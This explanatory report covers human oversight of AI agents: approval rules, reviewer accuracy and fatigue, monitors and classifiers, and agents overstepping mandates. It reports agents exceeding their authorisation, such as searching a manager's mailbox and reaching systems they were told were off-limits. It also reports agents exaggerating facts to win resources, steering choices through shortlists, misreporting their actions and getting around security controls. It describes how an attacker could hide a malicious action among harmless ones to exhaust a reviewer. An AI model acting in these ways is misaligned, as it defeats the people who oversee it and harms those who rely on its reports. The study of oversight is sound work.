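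This reply concerns the people who work with an AI agent, since the agent itself doesn't need encouragement. An employee who uses an agent to prepare a proposal may put more thought into it if an expert will catch the agent's mistakes before they embarrass him. A reviewer who knows less than he does, or who mainly wants to avoid blame, is unlikely to have that effect. The benefit also has to outweigh the time the review takes.

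### Which rules the cost argument counts against

The case that oversight rules hold delegation back is strongest for rules that require a long review of every result, whatever the stakes. It also applies to rules that send all requests to one busy person, make an approver take the blame without sharing the benefit, or stay the same as the agent improves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, and lists reviewing actions in batches as one alternative to approving each separately.

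The objection mostly doesn't apply to mandates, because they take staff time only once, when the firm writes them. If 40 hours of work on a mandate made it safe to use the 38-minute procedure instead of the 60-minute one, the firm would recover the time after about 110 tasks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly recommends letting routine work proceed without review within declared limits, and bringing in a person when the agent behaves unusually or its costs build up.

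After-the-fact review of a random sample avoids the delay and most of the work, but it misses most of the errors. If the employee does the 20-minute review for one result in five, delegating takes her about 8 minutes per task instead of 38, and 24% of the results are wrong. This is better than reviewing everything only if an undetected error causes a loss of less than about two hours. If the agent fails 3% of the time instead of 30%, sampling is better for losses of up to about 12 hours.

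## Whether human reviewers know enough to overrule an agent

Careful review is worth the effort only if the reviewer notices errors and corrects them well. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often people do this when checking the work of AI systems, and the results were mostly poor.

### What would show real control

A firm can't judge its reviewers by their approval rate, because even careful reviewers approve most of a good agent's proposals. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed purchases are bad. A manager who rejects exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a manager who rejects 30 at random, which would catch only about one bad purchase. The firm needs to know what share of the errors each manager catches, whether her rejections improve results, and how long she spends on each decision.

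A reviewer's rejections can make results worse when the agent is usually right. Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good proposals that she rejects. If stopping a wrong proposal gains the firm G and stopping a good one loses it L, her average contribution per proposal is wcG − (1 − w)fL. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and G equals L. A reviewer who catches half the errors then helps only if she rejects fewer than about 1% of the good proposals. If G is ten times L, she helps if she rejects fewer than about 10% of them.

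Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Without these, oversight creates an illusion of control, and people are responsible for harm they can't prevent. They note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. A person who signs off without being able to spot errors does little to reduce those risks.

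### How many errors people catch

People worried about inattentive reviewers before today's AI agents existed. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI system became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality system or none.

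More recent figures come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because a plan describes the work in terms the user understands, but plans may also contain more that needs changing.

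In another Anthropic test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Engineers at work may do better, since the testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it makes the automated check that it compared the testers with. Still, the danger was plain from the text, which suggests that most testers had stopped reading.

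Reviewers also need to know where to look for subtle errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 participants did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. One such program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

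Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. The table shows how far they got in each of two rounds.

| Stage reached | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
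| Fixed the defect (including two found by other routes) | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants checked something, but many didn't know what to check. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and self-rated beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the useful knowledge seems to have been about programming.

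Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the defect.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors typically come to light only when users inspect the output. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reviewer could in principle have acted on that evidence,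 but only by reading a long record closely.

People seem to help when they take part in the work. *SWE-chat* reports that a security scanner flagged vulnerabilities in code written mostly by the agent at 3.2 times the rate for code that people and agents wrote together. Other differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that people could steer during a task outperformed fully autonomous ones. Unlike a yes-or-no approval, steering lets people supply facts and preferences that the agent lacks.

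### The same work under different labels

How closely managers check a document can depend on who they think wrote it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, analysed reviews by 813 managers in human resources and finance. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets with built-in errors. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

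Across all managers, the label had no detectable effect. It did have an effect among managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, as 23% of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey reported. In this group, managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts had an average accuracy score of 0.44. The score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. Managers who thought an "AI employee" had written the drafts scored about 0.07 (16%) lower. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The human label caused no similar drop in accuracy.

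Managers could also request a further review. Doing so earned them a reward if they had caught less than half the errors and a penalty if they had caught more. In firms with AI agents on their organizational charts, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers requesting a review from 50% to about 72%. Requesting one is reasonable for someone who has checked badly, but it passes the work to another person. When an extra review was free, almost every manager asked for one.

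The affected group was small, probably fewer than 200 people divided among three labels. Firms also choose whether to put agents on their charts, so the experiment can't show that the charts themselves weaken review. Wiles and colleagues did find, however, that differences in AI use, industry and firm size didn't explain the pattern. If the effect is real, a firm that gives its agent a formal job description to make it more accountable could end up with less careful reviewers. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is ultimately responsible for each agent's work.

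### When there are too many requests

In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests.

Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. An approval rule that people can switch off may therefore lead to more delegation than its author intended.

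*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue would affect safety. The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be difficult, and an automatic guard that sends the riskier-looking ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

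Dangerous actions get through when the guard sends the reviewer too few actions and misses some itself, or sends so many that the tired reviewer approves them. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sends everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sends 72% of actions to the reviewer.

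An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, if the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

These modelling results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. If reviewers never tired, sending them everything would be safest. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is optimistic, because Anthropic's testers caught only about one danger in six early in a session. A shorter queue would do little to help reviewers like them unless it also made them read much more carefully.

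Reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from the viewpoints of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The model labeled 87 actions safe from the pragmatic reviewer's viewpoint, but only 45 from the cautious reviewer's.

### From approving to interrupting

People who have used an agent for longer tend to let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

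Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Some of the pattern may arise because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using it. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the sessions and don't measure whether the interruptions improved the results.

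Agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models also had less human involvement when the work was harder. Their actions had some human involvement 87% of the time on the simplest tasks and 67% of the time on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also take on more complex work.

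### Which decisions people can improve

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first circulated in 2025) developed a method for deciding which cases to leave to people. The paper considers an AI system that estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimates are calibrated, so 80% of the statements rated at 80% are true. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees the estimate classifies the statement correctly. If the system decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. A person should decide only when V(x) is higher than this.

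Suppose people are right 70% of the time when the system estimates its own chance of being right at 50%, and 90% of the time when it estimates 97%. Letting people decide would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points in the uncertain case and lower it by seven in the confident one. The best policy would send people only the uncertain cases.

V(x) also determines how much the system should tell the reviewer. If the estimate is 60% in half the cases and 80% in the other half, the system could show each case's estimate or describe every case as 70%. Showing the separate estimates is better if the average of V(0.6) and V(0.8) exceeds V(0.7). Separate estimates are better for any such pair if V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

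In an online fact-checking experiment with estimates from GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues found that people did best when shown the exact estimates. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as some economic models predict, but this did little harm. The larger problem was that they gave too much weight to their own information and too little to the AI's. On cases where the AI was confident, participants with its help were less accurate than the AI alone.

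In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then tested their predictions in a second stage, for which they had planned to recruit 2,000 participants. They compared five policies, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases made almost no difference.

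Better AI reduces what people can contribute. Agarwal and colleagues used the earlier participants' behaviour to project what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The participants were members of the public checking facts, and an expert who knows her firm's plans could add more.

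The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the AI's estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this assumption typically fails when the person's and the AI's information overlap in ways that the truth alone doesn't explain. For example, a manager and a purchasing agent who both relied on the same misleading vendor page would tend to make the same mistake. The method also needs calibrated estimates, which coding agents seldom provide. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but these questions are a much rougher signal of uncertainty than a probability.

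### How corrections hide an agent's decline

Good reviewers can create a different problem by hiding how often the agent is wrong, which *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls "masking". If the agent is right in a share s of cases and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, the share of finished work that is right is s + (1 − s)c. For example, if the agent is right two-thirds of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right, so anyone judging the agent by that work would overestimate its accuracy by 35%.

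Review also makes a decline in the agent's performance harder to see. If the agent's accuracy falls from 67% to 50%, the finished work goes only from 90% to 85% correct. The visible decline is 1 − c times the real one, where c is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects, so a firm with a better reviewer notices less of the decline. If a firm saw that its finished work was 90% correct and halved its reviews, accuracy would fall to about 78%, even if the agent hadn't changed.

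Counting corrections doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 10% to 20% while the reviewer tires and her catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. She corrects 7% of the work in both periods, but the share of work with errors she misses rises from 3% to 13%. Azevedo recommends basing the agent's authority on its uncorrected output. To do that, the firm has to keep the agent's original work and have someone grade a sample of it thoroughly.

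### Where future reviewers come from

Experts often learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it first. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for what happens when firms automate those simpler tasks and people no longer get the practice they need to become reviewers. Their model treats expertise as a stock S that changes at the rate

δ·T_e^γ·(T_m + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ) − d·S

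Here T_e is time spent on education, T_m is time spent on routine work, and T_sim is time spent practising in simulations. The fidelity σ measures how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The weight γ is the relative importance of theory, δ sets the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise decays.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate these values, but an example shows how slowly the problem could appear. Suppose γ is 0.3, expertise wears away at 5% a year, and a profession automates 80% of its routine work without adding simulations. Expertise would eventually fall by about 68%, but only by about 15% in the first five years. Firms could therefore cut junior jobs for several years before noticing a shortage of people able to review the work.

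Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. At a fidelity of 0.5, two hours in a simulation would teach as much as one hour of routine work. Catalini and colleagues point out that when senior staff correct an AI system, they produce data that can help automate their own work. The paper also cites evidence that demand for entry-level workers is falling in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that firms are already running out of capable reviewers.

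### Remedies that researchers and firms have tested

One remedy is to let software handle most requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

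Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The change replaced an approval rule with something closer to a mandate, so the agent decides more on its own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

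A firm can also confine an agent to a "sandbox", an isolated environment where the agent can't do much damage and so has less need to ask for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Timing human checks better is promising but less well tested. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents said they preferred to check in at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work. In half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error came in the first 18% of the run, so early checks make sense. These studies don't show how many errors a milestone check would catch.

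Telling reviewers how they did may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the second round, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise. Seeing the agent fail may have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11, in data from just six people, when a task the agent did correctly came in between.

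A firm could plant known errors among the agent's proposals, as Anthropic did, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would give reviewers feedback and let the firm measure how often they catch errors. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 planted errors, or 2,000 requests if one in every 20 contained a planted error. A busy engineering team might handle that many in weeks, but a manager who approves software purchases might not see that many in years.

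## Whether limits on an agent can be written and enforced

A firm whose reviewers miss most errors has good reason to prefer a mandate to an approval rule. That reason holds only if the firm can state the limit before the agent starts work and the agent then stays within it. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for a spending cap, but much less so for many other things a firm wants from an agent.

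### Incomplete mandates

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every possible situation. Park applies this idea to AI, drawing on Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. They argued that when a contract is incomplete, results depend on who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

Mandates are incomplete in the same way. The $1,000 rule for developer tools leaves open whether the agent may start a free trial that requires a copy of the customer list, or choose a plan that costs $50 a month plus a fee for every login. If the agent has to stop whenever the rule doesn't cover a case, the firm still has to handle many of the approval requests it wanted to avoid. Letting the agent go ahead gives it residual control in the situations nobody thought about.

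Firms could try to fill the gaps with a general standard, such as "act in the customer's interest". Software can easily check whether a price exceeds $1,000, but applying the standard requires judging what the customer wants and how the alternatives would have turned out, and two managers might disagree about both. Although the standard may still guide a capable agent, the firm can't use it to block a purchase automatically.

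Asking a second AI model to apply the standard could bring back some of the delays that come with approval rules. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which models judging other agents' actions held up authorised work by mistake far more often than they let unsafe work through.

If the firm writes down only what it can measure, it may get less of everything else. Park notes that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to put into a contract. For example, a sign-in service with weak security might cost $900 and one with strong security $1,100. A $1,000 spending cap leaves the agent only the weaker service, although the firm would probably have paid the extra $200.

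Limits are easier to write once something has gone wrong. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents against "authorization contracts", which state what a person assigned and which action falls outside the assignment. Each contract is based on a real case in which an agent overstepped, so the researchers already knew what to rule out, whereas a firm writing its first mandate has to guess.

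Residual control may also belong to a third party. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models agents that act inside a user's account on another company's platform. If the platform can block agents at will, users and developers invest too little in work that depends on access. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the agents may burden the platform and other people. The paper proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable safety and accountability requirements. Until platforms accept a similar rule, a firm's mandate may permit its agent to make purchases that a vendor's website blocks.

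### Steering the outcome from inside the limits

An agent can obey every written rule and still largely determine what a person chooses. Suppose five sign-in services satisfy the mandate, worth $10,000, $9,000, $7,000, $6,000 and $4,000 to the firm. The agent must give the manager a shortlist of three. It favours the $7,000 service, which is the quickest to set up, so it lists that one with the two worse ones. Even if the manager researches all three perfectly, she will pick the agent's favourite, and the firm will lose $3,000 compared with the best service.

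In general, an agent that must show k of the acceptable options can secure any of them except the k − 1 that the manager likes least. If the firm required a shortlist of four, the agent could secure only the $10,000 or the $9,000 service. A shortlist of five would end its control over the menu, but the manager would have more to read.

The agent would still control the framing. It could describe the same contract as $80 a month or as $2,880 over three years, and it could list its preferred option first or label it the default. Park cites research showing that framing and defaults influence choices even when the options stay the same. A fixed template showing the total cost and the renewal terms would remove some of this influence.

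Agents can also misreport the facts that a rule depends on. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) simulated pairs of AI agents competing for a limited resource. Each agent handled one security incident, and the resource went to the more severe incident. A software check stopped the agents from altering each other's incidents, but an agent could still delay the other's work by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. The check couldn't detect this because each agent had authority over its own record. Similarly, if urgent requests have a higher cap, a purchasing agent could mark an ordinary request as urgent.

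### When a guardrail rewards misreporting

Employees can also misstate facts to the agents they use. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when it pays to be honest with one's own agent. The user reports something to the agent, such as how much a purchase is worth, and the agent turns the report into an action. A guardrail then restricts or changes that action. Dube proves that no guardrail can have all of these properties:

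- **Binding:** after an honest report, the action taken differs from the best one the agent could have reached without the guardrail.
- **Truthful:** no other report would give the user a better result than the honest one.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still leads to the best action.

The proof is short. If the guardrail preserves capability, some report still produces the best action for the user. If the guardrail also binds, the honest report doesn't produce that action, so the user does better by misreporting. The theorem assumes that the agent responds to each report in a fixed way and that one reachable action is better for the user than all the others. It also assumes that the guardrail may remove actions from the agent's reach but not add new ones, and that everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

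Suppose an employee asks an agent to bid for a used server worth $200 to her team. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300 and gains $200 − b if it wins, so the best bid is $100, for an average gain of about $33. Like the guardrail in Dube's example, the firm's rule limits bids to 40% of the value the employee reports. If she reports the true value, the agent bids $80 and the average gain is $32. If she reports $250, the agent bids $100, so the rule gives her a reason to overstate the value by a quarter.

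A flat cap of $40 would remove her reason to misreport, because an honest report already gets her the highest permitted bid, but the average gain would fall to about $21. A flat cap of $150 would also keep her honest, but only because it doesn't affect this bid. The firm could instead have the agent pick the best bid from an approved list. She would then do best by reporting honestly, though she would lose out whenever the best bid wasn't on the list.

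Dube tested 25 language models from five providers as bidders, under a cap that reduced large bids without fixing a maximum. Exaggerating the value increased the payoff with every model. For most of them, honest reporting yielded about 15% less than the best average payoff. Under a hard cap of 40, exaggeration gained nothing with any model. A program searched for the most profitable report, so the tests don't show how many employees would find it or be willing to lie.

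"Best" in this theorem means best for the user, and the firm may want to block that action if the user's interests differ from its own. A flat $1,000 cap does this without giving employees a reason to exaggerate, unlike a cap that rises with a purchase's stated value or urgency. The firm can avoid this problem by basing variable caps on facts it can check itself, such as the number of employees who need an account.

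### Access rights and instructions

Firms can build a limit into the agent's access rights, so that software refuses any action outside it, or they can tell the agent what not to do. Kanchi notes that the two often differ, because companies grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while assignments can change by the hour. For example, an agent may have permission to cancel any job in a project when its task covers only one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems they had been told were inaccessible, and had compromised three outside organisations.

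Instructions alone often fail to keep agents within limits in tests where overstepping is useful. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a useful but unauthorised shortcut and a slower route within the limits, with no attacker involved. The most capable models overstepped in 43–61% of runs, usually by collecting more data than the task called for. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. Overstepping was usually avoidable: for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without it.

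*DelegationBench* reports that agents overstepped their limits in 10.5–26.6% of runs on the 286 tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, which are based on 44 real cases. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep. Some of the limits were also unwritten professional norms, so the results partly reflect the difficulty of stating limits.

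Agents seem especially likely to break a limit that makes their goal impossible. *ScopeBench* (2026) used 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by leaving the permitted area. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13–66% of runs. A purchasing agent faces a similar conflict when no suitable service costs less than its spending cap, so its instructions should explicitly allow it to return without buying anything.

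Newer models often follow instructions better, but a firm can't count on every release to improve. In one of Kanchi's tests, earlier models interfered with another agent's work in about nine runs out of ten, while two newer Claude models never did in 100 runs. The newer models' explanations mostly concerned harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their own assignment, so they might be less careful where no harm is obvious. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet in September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it had trouble staying within authorised tasks in safety tests. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to report its actions accurately. A firm that relies on instructions therefore has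 to retest them whenever the developer changes the model.

Software limits are more dependable. Kanchi added a program that checked each action against a written record of assignments, and it blocked every attempt to act on the other agent's incident. The number of runs in which the other agent missed avoidable deadlines fell from 14 or 15 out of 40 to at most one. Kanchi argues that companies can't tailor permissions to every task at scale. This seems too pessimistic for purchases, since the Agent Payments Protocol already lets a buyer authorise a budget for a single purchase. The argument is more convincing for work that managers assign in meetings and emails, where software has no record to check.

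### What firms and users report

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for its 2026 report *Agents Without Guardrails*, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. It found that 65% of the organisations had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). According to TechInformed, this includes 29% that suffered a measurable impact and 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm.

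EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from alarming results. The 65% figure is also a share of organisations rather than of agent actions. If one agent action in 10,000 went out of scope, a firm whose agents took 10,000 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. The figure could therefore reflect either frequent breaches or rare breaches by agents that take many actions.

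Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of survey respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access for their work. Only 34% checked an agent's authority at the moment it tried to act. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, told Mascellino that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced". Many of the incidents may therefore have involved limits that no software enforced, although the published figures don't link incidents to a lack of enforcement. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said that AI agents never exceed their intended permissions.

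In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these into 23 categories, several of which concern limits on agents.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
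| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Got around a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

Reddit users complained about ignored instructions ten times as often as about evaded security controls. This would fit software limits holding better than instructions, but users may also find ignored instructions easier to spot. Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. How often a failure appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many of these users had experienced it, so a failure's share of complaints doesn't show how common it is. Five of the 17 people asked about evaded security controls had experienced one.

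The users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. A firm that relies on complaints to learn whether its limits hold will probably hear about the milder breaches first.

### Limits that widen by habit

A firm may gradually loosen limits that worked at first. When a spending cap blocks a useful purchase, someone complains and a manager may raise the cap, but nobody complains that a cap is too high until something goes wrong.

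In the example of the firm that makes 100 purchases a quarter, the agent could at first settle the 80 purchases of $200 on its own. If the firm raises the $1,000 cap by 20% every quarter to get an urgent order through, the cap reaches about $4,300 after two years. The agent can then also settle the 15 purchases of $4,000, and the spending it controls rises from $16,000 to $76,000 a quarter. Delegation has increased even though the firm never decided that the agent was ready for larger purchases.

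Widening an agent's limits reduces review costs immediately, but the extra losses predicted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* may come much later. This helps explain why limits gradually widen.

Permissions can also outlast the work they were for. In the EMA survey, 38% of respondents gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped for good or been paused indefinitely, and many of the abandoned agents still had working credentials. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would deal with both problems, though they would occasionally stop an agent in the middle of useful work.

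### Agents that pass work to other agents

A purchasing agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, such as one that compares prices and another that tests the software. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along such chains because AI agents rarely question a request. If each agent passes on a restriction correctly 95% of the time, the restriction reaches the last agent intact after five handovers only 77% of the time.

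Spending limits can multiply in the same way. An agent with a cap of $1,000 per purchase could start five helpers with the same cap, and together they could spend $5,000 on one project. The firm can prevent this by having the payment system enforce a single budget that all the helpers share.

An agent may also use its access on behalf of someone who has none. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, and *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests for it in business software. For example, a purchasing agent that isn't allowed to see salaries might request them from a human resources agent so it can work out what a new tool would save. If the human resources agent checks only its own permissions, it will hand them over. It also needs to check the authority of whoever made the request.

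Users seldom report that an agent created unnecessary helpers or gave them too much power. These problems made up only 0.6% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found. This may be because few agents had helpers during the period studied, or because users rarely see what the helpers do.

A firm has less control when its agent deals with an agent that belongs to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with common rules, and the open internet. A firm can change the permissions of every agent in its own system. On a shared platform it depends on rules that other firms have also accepted, and on the open internet there may be no common rules. A firm's mandate can cap what its own agent pays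 a vendor's agent, but it can't make the vendor's agent describe the product honestly.

### Which tasks meet the assumption

Mandates work best for tasks where software can check everything that matters to the firm. Few tasks fully meet this standard, and the table shows how far some common ones fall short.

| Task | Limits that software can enforce | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing licences for a product already in use | Vendor, price, number of users | Whether staff still need it |
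| Choosing a new sign-in service | Price, contract length, list of vendors | Security, suitability, which options the manager sees |
| Handling customer complaints | Largest refund, list of permitted actions | Whether the customer got a fair answer |
| Researching a question in company files | Which folders the agent may open | Whether it needed what it read |
| Negotiating with another firm's agent | Highest price, longest contract | What it reveals, and whether the other agent is honest |

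Licence renewals closely resemble the purchases in the economic models, so the results about caps apply to them fairly directly. For the other tasks, the largest losses may be unrelated to price, as when a cheap sign-in service leaks customer data. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls when a result is hard to verify or an action is hard to undo. Both problems arise when an agent has already sent confidential data to a vendor.

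Firms can still split such a task and delegate the parts that written limits cover well. For the sign-in service, a security specialist could set the requirements and list acceptable vendors. The agent could then compare prices, buy a monthly plan under the cap and renew it, with no access to customer data until the specialist has approved the vendor.

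## Evidence on rules and delegation among people

Economists have studied the effects of limits that employers set for their staff in government offices, factories and laboratories. In some studies, researchers assigned the rules at random so they could separate a rule's effect from the habits of the organisations that choose to adopt it.

### Public purchasing in Pakistan

Procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, buy standard supplies such as printer paper for public offices, much as an AI purchasing agent would. An auditor must approve the purchases before the government pays. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran an experiment with about 600 of these officers in 26 districts. They gave one group more autonomy, offered another bonuses for buying at good prices, gave a third both, and changed nothing for the rest.

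The officers with more autonomy received cash that they could spend on small purchases without prior approval. Larger purchases still needed the auditor's approval, but the auditor could ask only for documents on a fixed list. The experiment therefore replaced an approval rule with a mandate for small purchases and limited what the overseer could ask for on larger ones.

Autonomy lowered the prices officers paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the auditor didn't cause delays, probably because an officer who can't get a purchase approved has little chance of earning a bonus.

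The same approval rule can therefore do little harm under one approver and a lot under another. A firm deciding whether to replace approvals with a spending cap should consider how its approvers behave as well as how much it trusts the buyer.

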